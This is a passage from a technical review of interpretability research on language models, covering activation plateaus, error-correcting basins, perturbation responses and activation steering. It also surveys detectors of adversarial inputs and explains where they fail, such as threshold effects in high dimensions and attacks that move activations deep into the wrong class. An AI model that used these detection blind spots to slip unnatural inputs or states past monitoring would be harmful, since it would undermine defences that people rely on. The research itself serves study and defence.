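In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the part of GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, that produces the plateaus and the steep boundaries between them. The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries steeper with every layer between the change and the measurement. A simple function shows how a mild effect can build up over layers. If t is the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, a starting position of 0.3 moves towards the nearer end, becoming 0.22 after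 one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. At the midpoint, each layer has a slope of 1.5, so the combined slope after ten layers is about 58.

Each transformer layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and the MLP block processes each position separately. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of the MLP blocks at their average values, but freezing the attention blocks had little effect. Plateaus also remained in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation. The gain of the MLP blocks, measured by the size of their Jacobians, peaked at the boundaries.

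### Testing whether some directions are privileged

Plateaus may be a form of error correction. A model that relies on superposition has to suppress the faint interference between overlapping features while still responding to a real change in any one of them. If so, it should react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change split between two features.

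Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. The rotation keeps the length of a constant, so only its direction changes. For each pair of directions, the test has four steps:

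1. Rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 towards the first direction by increasing angles, and measure the L2 change at the second-to-last layer. Take the median over 30 short passages.
2. Do the same for the second direction, and set a threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.
3. Find the plateau-breaking angle for each direction, which is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds the threshold.
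4. Find this angle for mixtures of the two, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, with φ from 0° to 90°.

They then fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α is that of the mixture. This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is an ellipse at p = 2 and approaches a rectangle as p grows.

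At p = 2, the rescaled curve is the circle x² + y² = 1. Rotating the axes doesn't change a circle's equation, so the two chosen directions look no different from their mixtures in the measurements. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outside this circle between the axes, so a mixture has to go further than a pure direction to break the plateau. When both pure directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, the sine of the angle for an equal mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the sine of that angle. This factor is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity.

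With p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic form vᵀAv, and the matrix A has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions. So a stream with 1,000 dimensions could not favour 10,000 separate features over their mixtures.

#### The measured exponents

Each concept direction in the experiment is the average difference between the activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The directions cover 14 concepts, ten languages and nine programming languages. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers. Random differences are average differences between the activations of unrelated pairs of passages.

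| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The concept directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Across all six models and every variation of layer, threshold and measure, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

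The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their concept directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

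Even a linear network could give an exponent above 2 for some pairs of directions. If the later-layer changes caused by the two directions partly cancel, a mixture has less effect than either direction alone. A cosine similarity of −0.1 between two equally large changes would raise the fitted p to about 2.36, while a similarity of +0.1 would lower it to about 1.76. These deviations should balance out over many pairs if cancellation and reinforcement are equally common. The test combines the two directions with only one choice of signs. Repeating it with one direction reversed would check whether cancellation explains a high exponent, because reversal turns cancellation into reinforcement.

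Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest that plateaus may reflect general robustness acquired in training, or that later layers may push unusual activations back towards the region that ordinary text occupies. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponent p did not reliably find features, so they regard p above 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a feature. Janiak and colleagues' exception is a smaller problem for using Gemma as the main model than it might seem, because the test needs a response that crosses a threshold but doesn't need a flat start.

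### Basins and the barriers between them

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped larger parts of the activation space in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated an activation through a full circle while keeping its length constant, passed every point through several layers, and calculated the output's speed, which is how far it moves per degree of rotation. Where the speed is low, the layers bring neighbouring points closer together relative to the rest of the circle.

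Real activations lay in wide basins of low speed, with peaks about 90° away on either side. Artificial activations with similar statistics also lay in such basins, so low speed at a single point doesn't identify a real activation. On circles through two activations, the speed rose to a barrier between real ones, whereas artificial ones generally shared a basin. Barrier height separated real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair.

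To test whether the basins affect what a model writes, Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to Llama's activations that moves them from English towards Chinese. Adding the vector at a fixed strength, tuned in advance, made 74.8% of next tokens Chinese on web text that differed from the tuning text. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that the basins affect the output. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text to isolate the MLP blocks, so the maps from those experiments omit most of the influence of context.

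### A proportional response in the same kind of model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found no flat region as they varied the perturbation size. They added random perturbations to the input embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the change at each layer. In the middle layers, the change was proportional to r^k, where r is the size of the perturbation and k = 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the perturbation doubles the change, as linearisation predicts. They repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on Phi-4-mini and found similar results.

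The reported plateau is across layers. For a perturbation of fixed size, the change in activations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Suppose a perturbation of 0.001 becomes 0.01 by layer 5 and remains at 0.01 until layer 20, while one of 0.002 becomes 0.02 and remains there. The change is then constant from layer 5 to layer 20 and exactly proportional to the perturbation's size. An activation plateau, by contrast, is a flat stretch in the response at one layer as the perturbation grows.

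#### Size, measure and direction

Perturbation size probably explains most of the apparent conflict. The perturbations in *Chaos in reason* mostly had an L2 size between 0.00025 and 0.0005. Jaca and colleagues chose them to be as small as the hardware permitted while keeping the response linear. Below that range, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic stopped the measured change from shrinking further. The exponent of 0.993 therefore describes the response very close to an activation and doesn't rule out a jump much further away.

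*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) varied only the size of the perturbations it added in LLaMA-2-7B. At a relative size of 0.01, perturbations added in the middle and late layers shrank with depth, while those added early grew. At a relative size of 0.0001, perturbations grew with depth wherever they were added, even in the same direction as the larger ones. The paper attributes the growth to the linear regime, in which the gains of successive layers multiply, and the shrinking to nonlinear parts of the network. Rounding might contribute to the growth if the calculation used 16-bit numbers, whose spacing just below 1 is about 0.0005.

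*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) shows that rounding can dominate the response to very small perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.1, growth across layers depended on the perturbation's direction, roughly in line with the Jacobian's singular values. At 10⁻¹⁰, direction hardly mattered, and even perturbations in random directions grew by very large factors. A response curve may therefore have at least three ranges: one where rounding dominates, one where the response is proportional to the perturbation, and one where the curve bends or jumps.

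The choice of measure also makes the results look further apart than they are. An exponent describes the shape of a response but not its slope. If a layer moves by 0.2r for perturbations of size r up to 20 and then jumps by 50, a fit to perturbations below 0.001 gives an exponent of exactly 1. The gentle straight line at the start of Giglemiani and colleagues' curves would also give an exponent close to 1, though they call it a plateau. If the same response were measured by KL divergence, it would have an exponent of about 2 and look flat.

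Direction is an unlikely explanation, because Heimersheim and Mendel also used random directions. But direction affects how much protection a plateau offers. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured responses by KL divergence, the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. A plateau that extends to 40° in random directions therefore doesn't guarantee stability to that angle in a direction an attacker chooses. Perturbing the DeepSeek model's activations in both random and optimised directions, from the proportional range up to half an activation's length, would test the explanation directly.

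#### Fading with depth, and later effects on the text

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the cosine similarity to the unperturbed stream returned towards 1 over the following layers. This alone is weak evidence that the model corrects the change, because the stream usually gets longer with depth. If its length grows from 10 to 100 while a perpendicular shift stays at 5, the similarity rises from 0.89 to 0.999. However, the change along the added vector also decayed exponentially, which the stream's growth can't explain, though part of the change may have moved into other directions.

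A perturbation that doesn't change the next token can still change later text. In about 90% of the pairs that Jaca and colleagues compared, the original and perturbed runs at first produced identical tokens and differed only in their hidden activations. Eventually one run produced a different token, and because that token became part of the context for later ones, the two texts quickly diverged. An activation plateau measured at one token therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer.

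### Changes of direction and changes of length

The constant-length rotations in the plateau experiments test only changes in an activation's direction, but a perturbation can also make it longer or shorter. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared rotations with length changes of equal L2 size in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. For an activation of length 20, a change of size 5 is either a rotation of about 14° or a 25% change in length.

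Changes of direction with a size of 5.0 led to a difference of 123.8 at the final layer, 24.8 times as large. Changes of length of the same size led to a difference of 38.9, 7.8 times as large. Vardhan and Teja applied a new change at every layer from 8 to 15, so these ratios don't measure the growth of a single perturbation.

| Layer | Difference after changes of direction | Difference after changes of length |
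|---|---|---|
| 8 (first change) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 (last change) | 35.9 | 12.7 |
| 23 (final layer) | 123.8 | 38.9 |

Without amplification, eight independent changes of size 5 would combine to about 14. By layer 15, the changes of direction had grown well past 14, but the changes of length had not. No new changes entered after layer 15, and the differences then grew by similar factors, 3.4 for direction and 3.1 for length. Some of this later growth may reflect the increasing length of the residual stream.

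Normalisation offers a partial explanation. It rescales an activation before each attention or MLP block, so doubling the activation's length leaves the block's input almost unchanged, while rotating the activation changes it. Length can still have an effect because the block adds its output to the unnormalised activation. The same output rotates a longer activation less than a shorter one, so changing the length before the block can change the direction after it.

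The added prediction error also rose steeply at first, then much more slowly as the changes grew. Doubling the size of the changes of direction from 1 to 2 raised the added error 2.7-fold, from 0.37 to 0.98. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raised the added error by only 10%, from 7.1 to 7.8, probably because the predictions were already close to useless.

Whether changes of direction or changes of length do more harm depends on the test and the model. At size 5, changes of direction added 5.4 times as much prediction error as changes of length. But on a test of subject-verb agreement, changes of length lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and changes of direction by 1.6. In TinyLlama, small changes of length added about five times as much prediction error as changes of direction. TinyLlama uses a different form of normalisation that also removes length, so normalisation can't be the whole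 explanation.

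## Comparing perturbed activations with natural statistics

Most tests summarize a layer's activations on ordinary inputs, then score how well a new activation fits that summary. Whether a perturbed activation looks natural depends on which statistics the test includes. Heimersheim and Mendel's artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as real ones, yet GPT-2 responded to them differently.

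### Each unit's own distribution

Measured in σ, a change of 1.0 counts the same wherever it starts. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, object that a change of 1.0 means something very different at an activation of 0 than at 15. They measure changes in quantiles instead. A unit's quantile C(a) is the share of ordinary inputs on which its activation is at most a. A quantile limit q lets the activation move anywhere between

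C⁻¹(max(C(a) − q, 0)) and C⁻¹(min(C(a) + q, 1)),

where C⁻¹ turns a quantile back into an activation. One value of q thus gives every unit its own limits, which also depend on where the unit starts.

Suppose a unit's activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Moving from 0 to 1 takes the unit from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Moving from 15 to 16 raises its percentile by less than 0.1, because almost all ordinary activations are below 15. With q = 0.1, a unit at 0 can move only between −1.3 and 1.3, but a unit at 15 can fall to 6.4 or rise without limit.

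The lack of an upper limit is a weakness if the aim is to detect unnatural activations. A quantile can't exceed 1, so the test hardly distinguishes an activation of 15 from one of 150, although they are 3σ and 30σ above the mean. Quantiles also work poorly after a ReLU, because it sets all negative pre-activations to zero. Xu and colleagues therefore measure units before the ReLU, at points where their distributions are close to normal.

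They used the limits to make adversarial images, but they also measured the effect of an ordinary iterative attack on a ResNet-50. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 4% of the pixel range (an L∞ bound), or about 10 brightness steps. In three successively deeper layers of a separate reference network, the unit that moved most shifted by 62, 83 and 90 percentile points within its distribution. A 90-point shift could take a unit from the 5th percentile to the 95th. These are maxima over a very large number of units, so a typical unit probably moved much less.

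Keeping the shift in every unit small doesn't guarantee that the predicted label stays the same. When Xu and colleagues kept the largest shifts in the same three layers of the reference network to between 0.06 and 0.09, the correct label still fell out of an adversarially trained ResNet-152's top five predictions for 61% of the images. The classifier's own units may have shifted more than those in the reference network.

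### Unusual combinations

Two activations can each be within their usual range and still form a very unusual pair. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. Activations of 1.5 and 1.5 are unremarkable. Activations of 1.5 and −1.5 would also pass a check of one unit at a time, since each unit is at least that far from its mean on 13% of inputs. But the difference between the two units has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean. Fewer than one ordinary input in a billion would produce a difference that large.

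### Kernel density

To judge whole activation vectors, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how crowded the surrounding region is. If the network assigns an image x to class t, the score adds up a contribution from every training image x_i of that class:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖² / b²).

Here h is the activation vector in the last hidden layer, and the bandwidth b sets how close a training image must be to contribute much to the score. With b = 1, an image at a distance of 1 contributes 0.37 and one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. With b = 10, they contribute 0.99 and 0.91, so the score barely distinguishes them. The best bandwidth varies between networks. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the best results with b = 3.79 for handwritten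 digits and b = 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

The method assumes that a perturbed image doesn't end up among ordinary members of its new class. When Feinman and colleagues followed an iterative attack on handwritten digits, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. They acknowledge that the test may miss an image that gets very close to the wrong class. Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries, which did well on neighbour-rank and local PCA tests, are probably such images.

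Feinman and colleagues therefore added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the classifier 50 times on each image, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measured how much the predictions varied.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two regions can be equally crowded but have different shapes. In an example from Ma and colleagues, two points have the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their 50 neighbours (0.19), but one point's neighbours spread out in about 1.5 dimensions and the other's in about 4.4.

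Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this difference. It rests on the same idea as Chan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-2, but it uses more than two neighbours and gives a number for each input instead of one for all tokens. If r_1 to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −[(1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3, while neighbours at 0.90, 0.95 and 1 give about 19.

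Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a higher LID because a perturbation can change every input value and so move the image out of the low-dimensional region that natural images occupy. The image's neighbours are then likely to come from several such regions, which together span more dimensions. The researchers compared each image with a batch of only 100 ordinary ones, used the 20 or 30 nearest, and calculated one LID estimate per layer. In their CIFAR-10 network, adversarial images stood out only in the fully connected layers and in the final class probabilities, where the difference was clearest.

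The LID estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. An activation in a sparse region can therefore have the same LID as one in a crowded region. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective for adversarial images made with a different network.

### Mahalanobis distance

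The Mahalanobis distance extends the idea of "standard deviations from the mean" to many correlated units. If μ is the mean activation vector and S the covariance matrix, the distance is

D(x) = √((h(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)).

For the two correlated units, D is 1.5 at (1.5, 1.5) and 6.7 at (1.5, −1.5).

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all classes, and score an image by the distance from its activations to the nearest class mean. They justify this by noting that if the activations of every class were normally distributed with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have the form that the classifier's last layer computes. Other distributions can lead to the same probabilities, so this doesn't show that the activations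 are normal, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they might be.

A test based on means and covariances also can't detect differences in other properties of the distribution. For example, Heimersheim and Mendel's artificial activations would have the same average D² as real ones. In convolutional layers, Lee and colleagues lose further detail by averaging each feature map over all positions. If a perturbation raises a feature by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another, the average doesn't change.

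#### Estimating the covariance

For a layer with 4,096 activations, such as CaffeNet's FC7, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from fewer than 4,096 images has directions with zero variance, so S⁻¹ doesn't exist. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so researchers can't invert a separate matrix for each class without simplifying it. They can estimate a shared matrix from all 1.3 million images, but then they have to assume that every class varies in the same way.

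Even if the inverse exists, it gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variance, where estimation errors distort the distance most. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which applies the distance to features of language models, stabilises the estimate with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This method blends the measured matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction. Suppose the average variance is 1, but one direction has a measured variance of 0.0001. A deviation of 0.1 in that direction counts as 10 standard deviations. If the equal-variance matrix makes up 10% of the blend, the same deviation counts as about 0.3. Shrinkage reduces false alarms from poorly estimated directions, but it can also hide real changes in directions where ordinary inputs vary little.

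#### Choosing the class and layer

Pooling all classes around one mean can make an unnatural activation look typical. If a unit's activation averages −5 for cats and 5 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, an activation of 0 is at the overall mean but 5 standard deviations from either class's mean.

The result also depends on which class serves as the reference. Suppose a perturbation changes the predicted label but leaves the activations close to those of the original class. Lee and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest class, which stays small, so their method doesn't flag the image. Feinman and colleagues use the predicted class, and the image looks suspicious because its activations have low density under that class.

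The best layer depends on the test. LID worked best near the output, whereas Lee and colleagues often got better results from earlier layers than from the last hidden layer. They combined the distances from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights learned from clean and adversarial images.

### Early results and later comparisons

Lee and colleagues compared the three tests on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for telling adversarial images from clean ones, where random guessing would score 50%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, like DeepFool, searches for a small perturbation that changes the label.

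| Attack | Attack used to train the detector | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | Same | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | Single-step | 16.2% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | Same | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% |
| DeepFool | Single-step | 76.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Same | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Single-step | 56.3% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

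These 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In Yun and colleagues' later comparison on CIFAR-10, LID had an AUROC of 56% to 86% against four attacks, even though its training included them. On ImageNet, its AUROC against projected gradient attacks was 98% if its training included them and 53% if it didn't. A high score may therefore mean that a detector has learned to recognise one attack rather than unnatural activations in general.

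Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, describe all three tests as heuristics without theoretical guarantees. Their own method compares an image's neighbours in activation space with its neighbours in a second space, created by rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number. Under several statistical assumptions, they prove a limit on how much the two sets of neighbours can differ for clean images, and a gap between clean and adversarial images. The result of any known test proves little if an attacker can take that test into account.

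### Setting a threshold

Testing whether activations are unusual requires a threshold for the distance D, which depends on the number of dimensions. A value 3σ from the mean is unusual for one unit, but each dimension adds 1 to D² on average, so ordinary points lie much farther from the mean in high dimensions. For a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is √4,096, or 64, and nearly all points lie within 2 of that value. A threshold of about 65.2 would flag 5% of ordinary inputs.

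A large change in one direction can have little effect on such a total. Suppose a perturbation moves a typical activation by 10σ at right angles to its existing deviation from the mean. The distance rises from 64 to √(4,096 + 100), or about 64.8, still below the threshold. The test would flag the change only if it exceeded 12σ. An activation exactly at the mean would also pass, with a distance of 0, although ordinary inputs almost never produce one.

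Real activations aren't exactly normally distributed, so researchers have to set thresholds from data. As Borji (2026) points out in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, these data should be separate from the images used to fit the test, because the fitting images give too low an estimate of the false-alarm rate. For example, if a researcher estimates the mean and covariance of normally distributed data from 10,000 images in 4,096 dimensions, those images have a typical distance of 64. New images from the same distribution have a typical distance of 83, because the covariance was fitted to the first set. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting images would therefore flag practically every new one.

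Yun and colleagues give a rule for choosing the threshold. The tester scores n ordinary images that played no part in building the test and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the desired false-alarm rate. With 999 images and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. Averaged over random choices of these images, the false-alarm rate can't exceed α if future images come from the same distribution.

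Any single threshold can still be inaccurate. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, thresholds based on 100 images gave an average false-alarm rate of 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points.

A change in the type of image can raise the false-alarm rate much more. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary images flagged 79% of pixelated ones and 35% of noisy ones, none of which had been attacked. Setting a new threshold from pixelated or noisy images brought both rates back to about 5%. An activation that fails a test is therefore unusual compared with those from a particular set of inputs, but not necessarily caused by an attack. Even with the correct threshold, if one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 50 false alarms for every adversarial input.

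### Detection at different budgets

A larger perturbation isn't always easier to detect. Feinman and colleagues compared two versions of an iterative attack, one that stopped as soon as the predicted label changed and one that kept going for a fixed number of steps. The table gives the share of adversarial images that had lower density or higher uncertainty than their clean originals.

| Images and attack | Average L2 size | Lower density | Higher uncertainty |
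|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stopped early | 0.48 | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, continued | 2.14 | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| Handwritten digits, stopped early | 2.62 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits, continued | 5.37 | 90.5% | 60.7% |

On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack moved the activations into emptier regions but made the predictions steadier than on the clean images. On handwritten digits, activations in empty regions and unsteady predictions both became less common. A likely reason for the steadier predictions is that the extra steps carry an image well past the class boundary, where the network is confident in the wrong label.

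A detector that has learned to flag uncertainty will then rate these images as especially unlikely to be adversarial. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why an uncertainty detector trained on a single-step attack had an AUROC of only 2.65% against the longer attack. It may also explain the 16.2% in Lee and colleagues' results.

Yun and colleagues tested a wider range of budgets, from 0.01 to 0.1 in L∞ norm, or about 3 to 26 brightness steps. They applied four attacks to a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 and used two scores:

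- Recovery testing uses small networks, trained on ordinary images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers, in line with the hypothesis of a few large shifts.
- Logit-layer testing alters the image slightly and measures how much the class probabilities change relative to the hidden activations. It also gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure.

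As the budget grew, recovery testing generally detected attacks better and logit-layer testing often did worse, though the details varied between attacks. Yun and colleagues don't test why logit-layer testing got worse. It puts weight on unsure predictions, so a plausible cause is that the network grew more confident in the wrong label, as in the experiment by Feinman and colleagues. Without that weight, the average AUROC of logit-layer testing over five attacks fell from 98% to 80%.

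The two scores can compensate for each other. Yun and colleagues combine them by converting each score to its quantile among ordinary images, converting that quantile to the matching number of standard deviations in a normal distribution, and adding the squares of the results. Unusually low scores therefore count as much as unusually high ones. Detection varied more smoothly across perturbation budgets when it used the combined score than when it used either score alone.

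These results do not show how much activations change as the perturbation grows. AUROC depends only on how clean and adversarial images rank, so it stops rising once every adversarial image ranks above every clean one, even if the activations keep changing. The attacks also aimed to change the label, not to find the largest activation change that each perturbation budget allowed.

Random noise of similar size had little effect. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the combined score flagged 4.5% of images with random noise of 8/255 and 17.5% of those with noise of 32/255.

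Borji tested much larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, with an L2 size of up to 16, about ten times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. These perturbations were clearly visible and were meant to make the image hard to recognise while keeping the network's label correct. At the largest size, the original network still labelled every image correctly with nearly 100% confidence, but a second network recognised only 49% of them. Detectors based on the original network's confidence flagged none of the images, while a Mahalanobis test on its hidden activations flagged all of them.

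## Activations edited directly inside the network

A perturbed photograph or edited text is still an input, however unusual, so the activations it causes are ones the network can reach. Researchers can also edit the activations directly, as in the plateau experiments on language models, and the result may be a state that no input produces.

Researchers often edit activations directly to find out what they represent. In activation patching, they overwrite all or part of an activation with values recorded on another input. In steering, they add a vector, often the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. If the output changes as they predicted, they conclude that the network normally uses the activation as they hypothesized. This conclusion may be wrong if the edit puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

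### How edits leave the natural distribution

An edit can produce an unnatural combination of activations even when each value in it occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the example of two units whose natural activations fill a disc. If the disc has a radius of 1 and its centre at (0, 0), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Checking each unit separately would miss this. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the units' axes avoids the problem.

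Grant and colleagues then tested three common edits in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space in which certain coordinates carry one variable, then swaps those coordinates between two inputs.

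Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance between paired points from two sets when the pairs are chosen to make that average as small as possible. If the natural values are 0 and 1 and the edited ones are 0.5 and 1.5, the EMD is 0.5. The baseline was the EMD between two sets of natural activations, which also differ somewhat. For all three edits, the EMD was above this baseline, even though such edits can change a model's behaviour just as researchers intend.

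### Harmless and misleading differences

An edit can move activations outside their natural distribution, and whether this matters depends on what researchers want to conclude. If the edit leaves the next layer's weighted sums unchanged, it can't mislead them about what that layer computes, but it could mislead them about how much each activation contributes.

Grant and colleagues also construct a case in which an edit has the expected effect for the wrong reason. Three ReLU units take a layer's four activations as input, and the network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of natural activation vector. The edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations of class B inputs.

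| Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both edited vectors to class A. For the first kind of B input, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is off for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The change to class A therefore may not show that the network uses this direction to recognise the class in natural inputs.

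As a safeguard, they suggest projecting the edited vector onto the region spanned by natural vectors of the intended class. In the example, this turns unit 3 off and removes the class A label, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the effect. But the projected vector is the average of the two natural class A vectors, and the network doesn't classify that average as class A. An average of natural activations needn't behave like a natural one, so the projection is weaker evidence than it seems.

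An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a class C, whose score rises with a separate context value. With natural activations, the network chooses class C only when the context value is above 1.25. With unit 3 wrongly on, it chooses class C whenever the value is above 0.75. Tests of the edit that used only context values of 0.75 or below would miss this change.

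### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

To reduce the mismatch, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of DAS. For each edited vector ĥ, they averaged natural activations that already have the values the edit should produce. If c is that average, the term is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

which falls as the edited vector approaches the average in position and direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight lowered the EMD without making the edits less accurate, meaning that the model gave the predicted output just as often.

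They then trained DAS using only a version of the term, applied just to the coordinates that carry the variables. In a small network with artificial activations and ten classes, this gave an EMD of 0.007 along the relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training. Accuracy was above 99% with both. When they trained DAS on one group of classes and applied it to another, the new term gave more accurate edits than ordinary training. Differences in EMD during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

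However, the term pulls edits towards averages, which can also be unnatural. Grant and colleagues also warn that a smaller mismatch doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful mismatches from harmless ones.

### Why no prompt exactly matches a steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1 over a language model's random initial weights, steering the model produces activations that no prompt produces.

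If the model uses smooth nonlinear functions, then for any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. An earlier result extends the argument to trained models by showing that training for a finite number of steps preserves this kind of property.

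The proof covers steering vectors drawn at random and those calculated as a difference of averages. A vector can be chosen to force a match at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because there are only countably many prompts, while activations can vary continuously. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of terminating within six decimal places, but it is never more than 0.0000005 away from one that does. Even a steering shift of a billionth of σ, too small to call unnatural, would leave the activations without an exact match. The distance to the nearest natural state is more informative, but Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of that distance to future work. Their theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their activations.

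#### Distance to the nearest prompt

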